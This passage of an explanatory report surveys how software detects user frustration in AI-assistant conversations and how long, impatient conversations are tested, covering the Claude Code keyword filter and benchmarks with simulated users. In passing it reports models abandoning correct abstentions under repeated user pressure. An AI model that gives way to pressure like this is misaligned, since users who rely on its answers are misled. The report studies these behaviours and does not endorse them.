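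GPT-5.1's score fell to 19.9%, barely above chance, when Saito and colleagues also gave it the assistant's previous reply. In one example, the assistant had explained how to write a search function and the user responded by pasting a line of code. The user was not dissatisfied, but GPT-based detection marked the message as dissatisfied once the reply was included. The researchers suggest that the models mistake a change of topic for a bad reaction. The phone-call study gave its models the full history and a description of the task. These make it easier to tell whether the system has ignored a request than a single earlier reply in an open-ended chat does.

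More text can also make labelling harder. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini identified 69% of feedback messages in three-message excerpts, about twice the share it found when labelling every user message in a whole conversation. The excerpts were also easier because each ended with a message that contained feedback.

Frustration is hard to detect partly because people have different standards. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 6,474 assistant replies that 90 people in China had rated from 1 to 5 while planning trips, meals, gifts or learning. Ratings of 1 to 3 counted as dissatisfied. A language model given no examples had an F1 score of only 0.17 at finding those replies. With a summary of the same person's ratings on other kinds of tasks, including what had separated their 3s from their 4s, the model's F1 rose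 to 0.37, which was the best of the methods tested but still low.

That test is harder than ordinary detection because the model had to predict a rating from the reply and the earlier conversation, without the user's next message. Its results still suggest a limit on any detector that applies one standard to everybody, since a user who expects detailed plans and one who wants a single recommendation may react in opposite ways to the same answer.

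### When frustration is rare

The best detector in the phone-call study, Llama 3.1 with two examples, found 96% of frustrated conversations and wrongly flagged 16% of the others. At those rates, if a third of 1,000 conversations were frustrated, it would find about 320 of them and wrongly flag about 107 others, so 75% of its flags would be correct. If only 5% were frustrated, it would find 48 of the 50 but wrongly flag 152 others, so only 24% of its flags would be correct.

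GPT-4o with two examples would then be preferable for a company that wanted to avoid treating calm users as upset, even though it had the lower macro-F1 score in the study. It found only 66% of frustrated conversations, but it wrongly flagged just 3% of the others. At a base rate of 5%, it would find 33 of the 50 frustrated conversations and raise about 29 false alarms, so slightly more than half of its flags would be correct. These calculations optimistically assume that both error rates would stay the same in a new setting.

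The real base rate depends on the setting and on how frustration is defined. In 24 of the clinical calls, Michael and colleagues kept every turn that the annotator could classify, and 11.5% of those turns were frustrated. Frustration was rarer in the travel-booking calls from 2002, but those callers were not planning real trips. Shao and colleagues found friction in about half of Claude conversations, but a product team that took this as the rate of frustration would greatly overestimate how often a detector's flags were right.

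### The keyword filter in Claude Code

Claude Code, one of the best-known coding agents, has used a keyword list despite the poor recall of such lists. On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the program's full, readable source code by including it in a file in a public software package (Kim, 2026, *The Claude Code Source Leak*). Developers soon found a filter that uses the list to check the user's messages for signs of frustration.

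Claude Code's filter is a regular expression, a pattern that a program compares with text character by character. According to Slashdot's *Claude Code Leak Reveals a 'Stealth' Mode for GenAI Code Contributions* (2026), quoting PCWorld, the pattern is in the file "userPromptKeywords.ts" and runs on every message. It matches "wtf", "horrible", "awful", "screw this", "this sucks" and some stronger expressions. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* also lists "so frustrating".

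A version of the pattern posted in the Slashdot comments would match none of the six messages in the file-renaming session, including "This is really annoying". But it would match "My test coverage is horrible, can you add some tests?", which expresses no frustration with the assistant. One commenter pointed out that "wtf! It is working!" would also count as negative.

A match appears to have no effect on Claude's reply. The PCWorld report said the code didn't indicate what the filter was for, but developers who examined the code said the filter records the message as negative in the product's usage data. Anthropic has partly confirmed this. In *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users’ Vulgar Language*, Tangermann reports that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, called the filter "one of the signals we use" to judge whether people are having a good experience and wrote that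 the results go on a dashboard. Tangermann also quotes a developer, Rahat Chowdhury, who found a fuller classification of mood that applied only to Anthropic employees and prompted them to share the transcript when it detected frustration.

The main argument for such a crude filter is cost. Kim told Scientific American that a regex is "computationally free", whereas checking every message with a language model would be expensive for a product with so many users. Kim described the result as a measure of product health that shows whether frustration rises or falls from one release to the next.

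Low recall matters less for tracking frustration over time than for deciding how to answer a particular person. If a filter always catches 1% of frustrated messages, and false matches are rare, the number of matches will double when the number of frustrated messages doubles. Comparisons over time become unreliable if the users change, for instance because a new release attracts people who swear more or who write in languages other than English. A rise on the dashboard therefore justifies looking for a problem but doesn't prove that one exists.

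The accounts of the filter do not establish how long Anthropic keeps the records, whether it connects them to individual users or whether it uses them for anything besides the dashboard. The leak did not include the code for Claude's web and desktop apps, as PCWorld noted in an article reposted on longform.social, so it doesn't show whether those apps have a similar filter. Anthropic did not respond to Scientific American's request for comment. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told the magazine that even with such a simple detector, how a company uses the information is a separate question, and that data collected for one purpose can end up being used for others that users never agreed to.

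## Can frustration be tracked from turn to turn?

Software can track a user's frustration from turn to turn, but only roughly. Most of the detectors described so far judged a single message or a finished conversation. An assistant that adapts its replies needs an estimate that is updated before each reply, using the conversation up to that point. Researchers have worked on such estimates for more than fifteen years, mostly for telephone systems, and even there accuracy is modest.

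### Judging afterwards and judging live

In the invented session about renaming files, the user's "no" at turn 9 could mean that they reject the script or only that they don't want the undo option. At turn 11 the user writes "shorter", which suggests that length is the problem and makes it more likely that they were only declining the undo option. Someone labelling the finished conversation can use that clue, but the assistant has to write turn 10 before seeing it.

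Bodigutla, Tiwari and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations*, built this difference into their models. They used 3,129 conversations with Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Their network processed the turns both forwards and backwards to predict the user's rating of a whole conversation, but only forwards to rate single turns, so that a live system could use it. Some of its inputs compared the user's request with their next one, because people often repeat a request that has failed. The system therefore has to wait for the user's next message to rate a reply, but it still has the rating in time for its next reply.

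One rating at the end of a conversation is cheap for a company to collect, but it doesn't give good turn-by-turn estimates. *Modeling and Predicting Quality in Spoken Human-Computer Interaction* (Schmitt, Schatz and Minker, 2011) reviewed an attempt to estimate satisfaction at each turn from such ratings. The attempt's average F-score across five levels of satisfaction was 0.252, compared with 0.20 for guessing.

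### What a change in the user's messages adds

The closest test on a chat assistant is the study by Saito and colleagues, which used dissatisfaction labels from the ChatGPT users themselves. It covered 107 English conversations with 824 user messages. The detectors received the latest message and at most one earlier message. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve in percent. Chance is 17.8, the share of messages labelled dissatisfied.

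| Detector | Assistant's reply only | User's latest message only | Latest message and assistant's reply | Latest message and user's previous one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 32.0 | 33.1 | 33.0 | 33.2 |
| BERT-mini | 31.1 | 30.9 | 30.3 | 26.4 |
| GPT-5.1, no examples | 20.3 | 25.9 | 19.9 | 23.7 |
| Local outlier factor, OpenAI embeddings | 26.2 | 20.0 | 27.5 | 32.8 |
| Local outlier factor, BERT embeddings | 24.3 | 21.2 | 25.5 | 22.0 |

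The first three detectors are classifiers, while local outlier factor is an anomaly detector. It turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and gives a high anomaly score to texts that lie in a sparser region than their nearest neighbours. Adding the user's previous message raised its detection score from 20.0 to 32.8, the largest gain in the study. This brought it level with the best classifier, but no method scored much above 33. The extra message did not change BERT-small's score and lowered the scores of the other two classifiers.

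BERT-small did almost as well when given only the assistant's reply. It may have learned more about which kinds of reply tend to disappoint people than about how disappointed people write.

Saito and colleagues think the previous message helps because it shows how the user was writing before. A short message may mean more from someone who began the session in full sentences than from someone who always types in fragments. The researchers looked at 30 dissatisfied messages that stood out more once the anomaly detector had the previous message. These averaged 10.4 words, compared with 27.6 for 24 messages that stood out even without it. The 30 messages also differed more in style from the user's previous message. One user went from "How do i uninstall wgcebas from my pc" to "Isnt there other way to delete it".

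This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. The detector treats the two messages as one text and checks whether that text is unusual among pairs from the whole dataset, so it never compares a user with their own habits. The style measure averages over the words in a message, so it is noisier for short messages, which could seem to change style more for that reason alone. The benefit also didn't carry over to Polish, Spanish and Japanese, where adding the previous message lowered the score in four of six comparisons. Those samples had only 29 to 192 messages, too few to distinguish a real difference between languages from noise.

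A change of topic misleads such detectors because it also changes the user's vocabulary, message length and style. In the file-renaming session, the user goes from "This is really annoying" at turn 5 to a question about hidden files at turn 7, a large change that signals relief. Message length is misleading too. The user's six messages have 25, 7, 13, 8, 1 and 1 words, so a detector that flagged shrinking messages would react at turns 3 and 9 but not to the open complaint at turn 5. Other users are dissatisfied without changing how they write. One person in the ChatGPT data asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick and then "5 more". The anomaly detector gave the second request a low score, although the user had marked the list before it as dissatisfying.

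A longer record of the same person gives a better baseline. In a test on 20 people by Wang and colleagues, a summary of each person's past ratings raised the model's F1 from 0.046 to 0.351. Also adjusting the model's scores to match each person's usual spread of ratings raised it to 0.405. A live assistant could not make that adjustment in the same way, because the method ranks a whole batch of replies before giving any of them a final score. The assistant would also need past ratings, which few users provide.

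### Three ways to combine signals

Zhao, Misra and Pandey (2026), in *TRACE*, describe a system from Amazon that searches old logs for dissatisfied users and traces each problem to a faulty instruction or document. A language model lists the signals in a session and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1. The program multiplies each confidence by a fixed weight:

- 1.0 for corrections and for system errors, such as a failed database query
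- 0.8 for repeated requests, rewording and requests for clarification
- 0.5 for negative sentiment, abrupt changes of topic and giving up

The session's score is the largest product of a signal's weight and its confidence, c = max(weight × confidence). The system passes a session on for diagnosis if the score is at least 0.7 or if there was a system error. Negative sentiment can score at most 0.5, so a user whose only signal was "This is really annoying" would never trigger a diagnosis. A repeated request needs a confidence of at least 0.875 to trigger one. Because the rule takes the maximum, ten weak signals score no higher than the strongest of them alone, and nothing that happens later can lower the score. That suits a tool that picks logs for engineers to examine, but it would work poorly in a live assistant.

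Zhao and colleagues tested the detector on 60 synthetic conversations with a dissatisfied user and 15 without. It made no mistakes, but neither did a language model that they asked whether the user was dissatisfied, so the test was too easy to show whether the weights help.

Schmitt and colleagues, who study spoken dialogue, developed a score called interaction quality, which runs from 1 to 5 and can rise again after it falls. Three students gave a new score after each of 4,885 exchanges from 200 calls to a bus-information line. The researchers used trained raters because callers' own ratings vary too much from person to person to support a general model. Even so, the three raters each gave a different score in 21% of exchanges, though their scores tended to rise and fall together (a rank correlation of 0.72).

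A program then learned to predict the middle of the three scores from running totals for the whole call and from the last three turns. Its average recall across the five levels was 61.6%, against 20% for guessing. Adding a human's labels of the caller's anger hardly helped. With only information from the speech recogniser, such as how often it had failed to understand the caller, the program reached 60.5%. Typed chat has no such automatic record of misunderstandings, so the method may work less well there. *Analysis of Temporal Features for Interaction Quality Estimation* (Ultes, Schmitt and Minker, 2016) later found, on the same kind of data, that inputs describing earlier turns contributed most to the estimate.

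These figures are probably too high. Ultes (2020), in *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs*, trained a network that reached an average recall of 0.75 when parts of the same call appeared in both the training and test data, but only 0.54 on entirely new calls. An older method fell from 0.55 to 0.44. Human raters reach about 0.69. The network's errors were mostly small, and 94% of its estimates on new calls were within one point of the right score.

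Saito and colleagues' results have a milder form of this problem, because they also allowed messages from one conversation into both sets. Their detectors received at most two user messages at a time, which limits the overlap, but neighbouring pairs still share a message. The researchers acknowledge that keeping each conversation entirely within one set would be a stricter test.

With a running score, the failure of an old task can also lower the score of a new one. Bodigutla and colleagues rated each Alexa turn independently, partly because raters keeping a running score agreed less when a conversation covered several tasks. Their model then learned how much weight to give each turn in the overall rating, since one important failure can outweigh several successes.

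In rubric-based methods, a language model judges the conversation against a list of criteria. SPUR, the best known, derives its criteria from conversations that people have already labelled. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) uses SPUR to give each conversation a satisfaction score and a dissatisfaction score, then subtracts one from the other to get a result between −100 and 100. An assistant could recompute this result after every turn. But when Zhang and colleagues compared several methods with human scores for 112 conversations, SPUR's estimates were biased, and models they prompted directly tended to overestimate satisfaction. They also warn that scoring replies one at a time can miss negative emotion that builds up.

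### Scoring the twelve-turn session

Interaction quality is the easiest of these methods to apply by hand because the raters' rules are public. According to Ulm University's *Updated Parameterized & Annotated CMU Let’s Go Database (LEGOv2)*, every conversation starts with a score of 5, which normally changes by at most one point per exchange. Sudden frustration can lower the score by two points, and the score should recover slowly after a long bad stretch. The scores below are one reasonable reading, and another rater's could differ by a point.

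| Turn | The user's message | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for a short script and can't install anything | 5 | Every conversation starts here |
| 3 | "It has to run without installing anything." | 4 | The reply ignored a condition |
| 5 | "... This is really annoying." | 2 | The same failure again, with open frustration |
| 7 | "OK, that runs. Can it skip hidden files?" | 3 | The script works, but the score can rise by only one point |
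| 9 | "no" | 3 | An answer to the question would justify 4 and a rejection 2 |
| 11 | "shorter" | 2 | The assistant has rewritten the script without being asked and made it longer |

"Shorter" shows almost nothing by itself. The score of 2 shows that the session has gone badly and has got worse since turn 9. It doesn't establish that the user is frustrated, because interaction quality measures how well the conversation is going more than how the user feels. Under the rating rules, even anger need not change the score if the system did not cause it.

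TRACE's rule would treat the same session differently. If the model were 90% confident that turn 3 repeats a condition, the score would be 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, just above the threshold. The session would then stay flagged to the end, even at turn 7, when the user has a script that runs.

### How false alarms accumulate

Even a low false-alarm rate adds up over a long session. If a detector wrongly flags a calm turn with probability p and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n calm turns is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 2% per turn, the chance is about 64% over 50 calm turns, or about 40% if the detector checks only the user's 25 messages.

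Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because some people's normal style resembles frustration. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 20% of turns from one user in ten and none from the others. The average rate is still 2%, but now only about 10% of sessions contain a false alarm. Each of those sessions has about ten false alarms, so the same few people are misjudged repeatedly.

How long a frustration flag lasts matters as much as how often it occurs. If a detector wrongly flags a calm user on 2% of turns, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 50-turn session is 64%, however long each flag lasts. If a flag lasts for the rest of the session, the user is wrongly marked as frustrated for about 38% of the session on average. If each flag expires after three turns, the share drops to about 6%.

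Gradual decay has a similar effect. A simple version halves the old score at each user message and adds the new evidence. Suppose the evidence in the file-renaming session is 0.5 at turn 3, 1.0 at turn 5, 0 at turn 7, 0.2 at turn 9 and 0.5 at turn 11. These numbers are invented for illustration. The running scores are then 0.50, 1.25, 0.63, 0.51 and 0.76. With a threshold of 0.7, the assistant would treat the user as frustrated at turns 5 and 11.

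Unlike TRACE's maximum, this sum lets weak signs add up, which helps when a user grows impatient without saying so. It can also cause false alarms, because a user whose ordinary style produces evidence of 0.4 in every message would reach the threshold at the third message and stay above it. Subtracting each user's normal level would prevent this, but the assistant needs several calm messages to learn that level, and in some sessions the problems start with the first reply.

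Requiring repeated evidence reduces false alarms. If the detector wrongly flags 2% of turns and its errors are independent, the chance of two false alarms in a row somewhere in 50 turns is only about 2%, while the chance of any two, however far apart, is 26%. But this rule also lowers recall. A detector that catches 60% of frustrated messages would catch both of two consecutive ones only 36% of the time, if its misses are independent, and the rule would ignore a single outburst such as the one in turn 5. It also does little for people whose normal style triggers the detector. If 20% of a user's turns are wrongly flagged, the chance of two false alarms in a row is still 82%.

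A reset sets the score to zero when something suggests that the trouble is over. If "OK, that runs" at turn 7 triggers a reset, the score at turn 11 is 0.60 instead of 0.76, and "shorter" no longer counts as frustration. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the user felt, which the text doesn't show.

A new topic is a less reliable reason to reset. TRACE can split a long log where the topic changes and judge each part separately, but it also lists an abrupt change of topic as a possible sign that the user gave up. Under the interaction-quality rules, raters judge a new, independent request without regard to the history, but its first score must equal the last score of the previous request. Whether the score then recovers depends on the user's next few messages.

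### Fatigue or satisfied brevity?

Tired users and contented users both write short messages, so message length alone can't distinguish them. The "no" at turn 9 of the invented session could have come from either. None of the studies in this section labelled fatigue, so their scores don't show whether a detector could tell the two apart.

Other clues might help, such as the number of seconds between one user request and the next, which Bodigutla and colleagues gave their model. A tired person may take longer to reply, but so may someone who is reading carefully or has left the room. The user's earlier behaviour is probably more informative. Someone who corrected every small mistake at the start and now accepts everything may be tired, but the replies may also have improved. To tell which, the assistant would have to know whether its recent answers contained mistakes, and if it had known of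 any, it could usually have fixed them.

Researchers could test this more directly by asking people at intervals how tired they are, planting a small error late in the session and recording who still corrects it. A satisfied user who writes short messages should still correct the error, whereas a tired one may let it pass.

Some users stop writing after a dissatisfying reply, which leaves a detector no further message to analyze. Saito and colleagues removed 50 of their initial 157 English conversations, nearly a third, because the user had left immediately after a reply they marked as dissatisfying.

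## How are long conversations with impatient users tested?

Researchers test long conversations with fixed scripts, replayed logs or user simulators, which are programs, usually language models, that play the user. The main difference is that only a simulator's next message can depend on what the assistant has just written. This matters because people mostly grow impatient in response to the assistant's replies.

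A fixed script sends every model the same messages, which makes the test easy to repeat and the models easy to compare. Scripts suit tests of resistance to pressure. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) describes a test in which simulated users kept making wrong suggestions about medical questions. Larger models were better at keeping a correct answer. But in cases where the models had at first declined to choose an answer, the pressure lowered three models' abstention rates by 29.5, 41.5 and 50 percentage points. A script also can't adapt to the model's replies, so a user scripted to complain at turn 5 will complain even if the model solved the problem at turn 4.

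Replayed logs use real people's wording. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark built from real patients' questions, GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on patients' first questions and 59.0 on their second. Later questions may be harder, so the drop doesn't show that conversation length caused it. Replay also becomes unrealistic when a new model answers differently from the one in the log. In the file-renaming session, "That's three times I've said it" would make no sense if the new model had followed the condition at turn 2. Replay therefore works best for testing a single reply to a fixed history.

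A user simulator can react to the assistant's replies, so researchers can measure whether a conversation recovers from a mistake, how long it lasts and whether the user gets what they wanted. But the results depend partly on how the simulator behaves, and two models may end up in quite different conversations.

### Splitting one request across turns

The best-known experiments with simulated users don't involve impatience. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split each of 600 complete requests, including programming tasks, database queries and arithmetic problems, into small pieces called shards. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out when he will have 60. The simulated user first asks only how long before Jay is ready, then supplies at most one further fact per turn. The conversation ends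 when the model answers correctly or the user runs out of facts.

The researchers ran 15 models ten times on each request. On average, models scored 39% lower when they received the facts over several turns than when they received the original request at once. When they received all the reworded facts as a list in one message, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

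Performance fell mainly because the models became less consistent. A model's near-best result on a request (the 90th percentile of its ten runs) fell by 16% on average, while the gap between its near-best and near-worst results more than doubled, to about 50 points. Two people who supply the same facts in the same way can therefore get results of very different quality. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, even splitting a request into two pieces caused the problem.

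Models often answered too soon. On programming and arithmetic tasks, they scored 30.9 when they first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. This is a correlation, but it fits the researchers' explanation that models fill gaps with guesses and then stick to them. On translation, however, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did no worse when a document arrived two sentences at a time, presumably because a new sentence rarely changes the translation of the earlier ones.

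Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, repeated four of the six tasks with newer models and again found large losses, but they dispute the diagnosis. GPT-5.2's score fell from 92.7 to 48.5 (though its four printed scores for the complete requests average 91.1). They argue that models fail at inferring what the user wants, not at carrying it out. Training rewards models for being helpful straight away, so an early guess at what a typical user would want is reasonable. The problem arises when the user adds another fact without objecting to the guess, and the model takes this as approval.

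Their remedy is a "mediator", a second model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request. It follows a few general rules that another model derives from pairs of failed and successful attempts. The mediator raised GPT-5.2's score to 72.6, recovering slightly more than half of the loss. Better recall of earlier facts helped much less. A memory tool raised GPT-4o-mini's average from 53.6 to 56.5, while the mediator raised it to 73.9. One of the mediator's rules was to take facts only from the user and ignore the assistant's replies, which fits Huang and colleagues' finding that old replies contaminate new ones.

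The mediator's success supports the idea that models misread the conversation, but not the paper's stronger claim that larger or better-trained models cannot solve the problem because the user has left out essential information. Information is missing in the early turns, but the simulated user has stated every fact by the last turn, and the mediator works from the same conversation. The high multi-turn programming scores of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* suggest that a better model could learn to do what the mediator does.

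The size of the loss also depends on the task. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) split 750 factual questions into successive clues and tested ten models that could look up documents. Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average when the search used everything the user had written so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest message. They scored leniently, counting the best answer given at any point in the conversation.

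These simulated users never lose patience, complain or leave, and they always have another useful fact to add. Laban and Hayashi list giving up in frustration among the behaviours their simulation lacks, and they expect larger losses in real conversations. But real users can also object to a wrong guess, which might prevent some of the failures.

### Did the replies grow longer?

Laban and Hayashi measured the length of each answer, such as a program or database query, excluding the surrounding explanation. On three of the four tasks, the first attempt was about as long as the answer to a complete request. Later attempts got steadily longer, and final attempts on the four tasks were 20% to 300% longer than single-turn answers.

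Some of that growth could be a selection effect, because only conversations that keep failing reach a fifth or sixth attempt, and those may involve harder tasks. The comparison of fully correct answers is more convincing. Correct programs averaged 850 characters after a split request and 668 after a complete one, making them 27% longer. Correct database queries were 14% longer. Models are more likely to answer a split request correctly when the task is easy, which should have made those correct answers shorter. The researchers think that models keep material from earlier guesses even after the user has supplied facts that make it unnecessary.

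Conversations with shorter replies also went better on five of the six tasks. On programming, for example, the 20% of conversations with the shortest replies scored 55.3, and the 20% with the longest scored 42.5. The comparison used runs of the same model on the same request, so harder requests can't explain the difference. But a conversation that has already gone wrong may produce longer replies, so the result doesn't prove that brevity caused the higher scores. On the remaining task, which required commands for other software, the shortest replies did worst.

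### EvolIF and its patience counter

*One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces EvolIF, a benchmark in which the simulated user has limited patience. It uses 541 topics and 12 groups of conditions, such as writing in lower case, including an exact number of bullet points or staying within a length. At each turn the user continues a topic, starts a new one or returns to an old one, and may add, change or drop conditions. A reply succeeds only if it meets every current condition. Software checks nine groups, and GPT-4.1 judges the other three, which concern emotion, style and the reader's age.

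Patience starts at 3. Each failure lowers it by one, each success restores it to 3, and the conversation ends when it reaches 0. The equation in the paper, including the January 2026 version, has the two cases the wrong way round, so that a success would use up patience. The text around it leaves no doubt about the intended rule, because it describes a conversation that ends after consecutive failures. An invented conversation of 11 turns (here counting one request and its reply as a single turn, as EvolIF does) would go as follows:

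| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail | fail | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Patience afterwards | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Endurance measures include the length of the conversation (11 turns in this example), the number of successful turns (five), and the longest run of successes (three). Another gives partial credit for replies that meet some of the conditions. Robustness is the share of turns that succeeded, here 5 out of 11, or 45%. Recovery is the share of failures followed immediately by a success. The failure at turn 11 doesn't count because nothing comes after it. That leaves two recoveries (at turns 5 and 8) from five failures, or 40%.

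Jia and colleagues ran ten models through 150 conversations each. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | Turns before patience ran out | Successful turns | Longest run of successes | Recovery | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 14.1 | 8.8 | 29.1% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 16.4 | 11.4 | 7.2 | 27.5% | 60.8% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 24.3% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.6 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 15.9% | 44.4% |
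| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 19.1% | 39.4% |

All ten models date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how long current assistants would last. Conditions on length were among the harder ones. The models met them 66% of the time on average, and GPT-5 met them 80% of the time. An assistant may recognise that a user wants a shorter reply and still get the length wrong.

The recovery scores understate models' resilience. Every conversation ends with three failures in a row, and the first two always count as failed recoveries. A model that made one mistake, recovered at once and later failed three times in a row would score one in three, however many turns it had handled correctly in between. GPT-5 averaged about 5.2 failures per conversation. If its chance of recovering were the same after every failure, that average would imply a chance of roughly 38%, higher than its recovery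 score of 29%.

EvolIF also counts a model as having recovered when it satisfies the next request, even if it leaves the earlier mistake in place. The program builds each request from the topic, the old and new conditions and the user's writing style, without using the model's last reply. The user never points out a mistake or asks for a correction. EvolIF is therefore closer to a long script whose ending can vary than to a simulation of a user becoming frustrated.

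Jia and colleagues also varied the starting patience. On the measure with partial credit, raising it from 1 to 3 increased GPT-5's score from 7.0 to 17.1 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 2.0 to 5.2. The researchers conclude that more patience widens the gap between models. This is true in points, but GPT-5 scored between three and four times as high as Llama at both settings, so patience raised both scores more than it changed the ratio between them.

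### A simulated user who gets angry

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, built a user simulator that expresses impatience in words. It can also ask for services that don't exist, digress or send incomplete messages. The researchers tested it with agents that use other software to look up information and make bookings. They used 89 tasks from MultiWOZ, a collection of travel and restaurant bookings, and 157 harder airline and shopping tasks from tau-bench.

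Two events can trigger impatience. One is a message in which the agent says that it has failed or can't do something. The other is a delay, which the program defines as any point when the user has provided all the necessary information but the agent hasn't finished the task. Each trigger makes an angry message more likely. The program randomly chooses whether that message is an insult, a threat (such as legal action or a public complaint) or a demand to hurry up. After the first outburst, the user remains cynical until the end.

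The angry user still has to supply everything the agent needs. The researchers repeated any conversation in which the user left something out, so missing information shouldn't explain the failures. A task counted as a success only if the agent's bookings and changes exactly matched the correct result. The first four columns of numbers show the percentage of tasks completed, and the last two show the percentage of the agent's messages on MultiWOZ that contained an apology.

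| Model | MultiWOZ, cooperative | MultiWOZ, impatient | tau-bench, cooperative | tau-bench, impatient | Apologies, cooperative | Apologies, impatient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92.7 | 90.7 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 1 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 23.6 | 26.7 | 12.0 | 8.8 | 16 | 36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 77.8 | 69.4 | 41.4 | 37.6 | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.3 | 41.0 | 27.9 | 24.8 | 3 | 25 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6 | 47.5 | 21.8 | 17.8 | 16 | 35 |

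With impatient users, Llama-3.1-70B lost 15 points on MultiWOZ, while GPT-4.1-mini barely changed. Each MultiWOZ figure comes from 356 runs, so differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance. Most models lost more when the user kept changing the subject than when the user was impatient.

Every model apologised much more to impatient users. Shim and colleagues suggest that this lowered success, because an agent had only 30 steps per task and each message used one. Llama's results are consistent with that, since the share of its MultiWOZ runs that failed by reaching the limit rose from 22% to 35%, an increase nearly as large as its drop in completed tasks. But when the researchers raised the limit to 50 steps for two other models, the gaps remained. Qwen3-30B completed 47.8% of tasks with cooperative users and 41.0% with impatient ones, almost the same as before. GPT-4.1-mini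 also apologised far more to impatient users, but its success rate didn't fall much. An apology uses an extra step only if the agent sends it instead of doing something useful, and the researchers didn't count how often that happened.

Agents also passed impatient users to a human more often. In an earlier experiment with 240 runs per condition, GPT-4.1-mini did so 17 times with cooperative users and 87 times with impatient ones. The researchers removed this option from the main tests because agents used it so often. That made the results easier to compare, but it left out one of the most common ways real customer-service systems respond to angry customers.

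The simulator can also produce training data. A small model trained only on conversations with cooperative users completed 91.6% of MultiWOZ tasks with cooperative users and 85.1% with impatient ones. When its training data included all four kinds of difficult user, the figures rose to 93.5% and 89.6%. The test users came from the same simulator as the training data, so the model might not improve as much with real customers.

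### How realistic are these users?

For each pair of conversations in the human evaluation of Shim and colleagues' simulator, three people chose the user who seemed more realistic. They preferred the simulator's impatient users to those from a simpler, prompt-only version 83.3% of the time. The evaluation included no real impatient users, so it only shows how the two simulators compare with each other.

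Shea, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared real people with users simulated by *SAGE*, a simulator for testing business chatbots. Two trained annotators rated how human the users' messages to a sales assistant seemed, on a three-point scale. Simulated users averaged 2.58 and real people 2.90. Both groups averaged 2.85 on whether their messages followed logically from the conversation. These users were ordinary shoppers, though, and frustration may be harder to imitate.

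*VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026), a later toolkit from the same group, uses a language model to judge realism by checking whether each message fits the profile, goal and background knowledge assigned to the simulated user. A simulator can do well on this check by following its instructions, even if no real customer would write that way.

Simulated users probably express anger too strongly and stay angry too long. Extremely negative messages were very rare in the Google study of coding conversations, and in the ChatGPT data many dissatisfied users simply left. An agent that copes with insults and threats may still fail to notice when a user quietly repeats a condition. Real users can also calm down, as the user in the file-renaming session does at turn 7 ("OK, that runs"), whereas the simulated user stays cynical after the first outburst.

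EvolIF has the opposite problem because it restores the user's patience too quickly. In the file-renaming session, its counter would fall to 1 after the second failed script and return to 3 as soon as one worked, as if the user had forgotten the two failures. The counter also drops by the same amount for every failure, although the diary study by Bessière and colleagues linked frustration to the importance of the task and the time lost. The patience value of 3 determines when a test stops, and the paper doesn't show that real users leave after three failures.

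These benchmarks also don't score whether the model adapted well. EvolIF measures whether replies meet the stated conditions, and the angry-user tests measure whether the agent finished the task. SAGE and VISTA use a language model to rate replies for helpfulness, coherence, verbosity, relevance and faithfulness. The verbosity rating could catch a reply that is too long, but none of the five ratings covers whether the assistant noticed frustration, responded sensibly to it or saw frustration that wasn't there.

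### A paired test of adaptation

A more direct test would give a model the same task and the same history, then vary only the tone of the user's last message. The first four turns of the file-renaming session could serve as one such history. By then the assistant has written two scripts that need an outside package, although the user can't install anything. The next message could have three versions:

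| Version | The user's message |
|---|---|
| Calm | "This version still needs a package, and I can't install anything. I ran it just now on the same machine as before." |
| Frustrated | "This version still needs a package, and I can't install anything. This is really annoying and I'm getting fed up with it." |
| Terse | "Still needs a package. Can't install anything." |

All three versions describe the same problem. The calm and frustrated versions have the same number of words, so message length would not explain a difference between the replies to them. The terse version would show whether the model treats a short message as an angry one.

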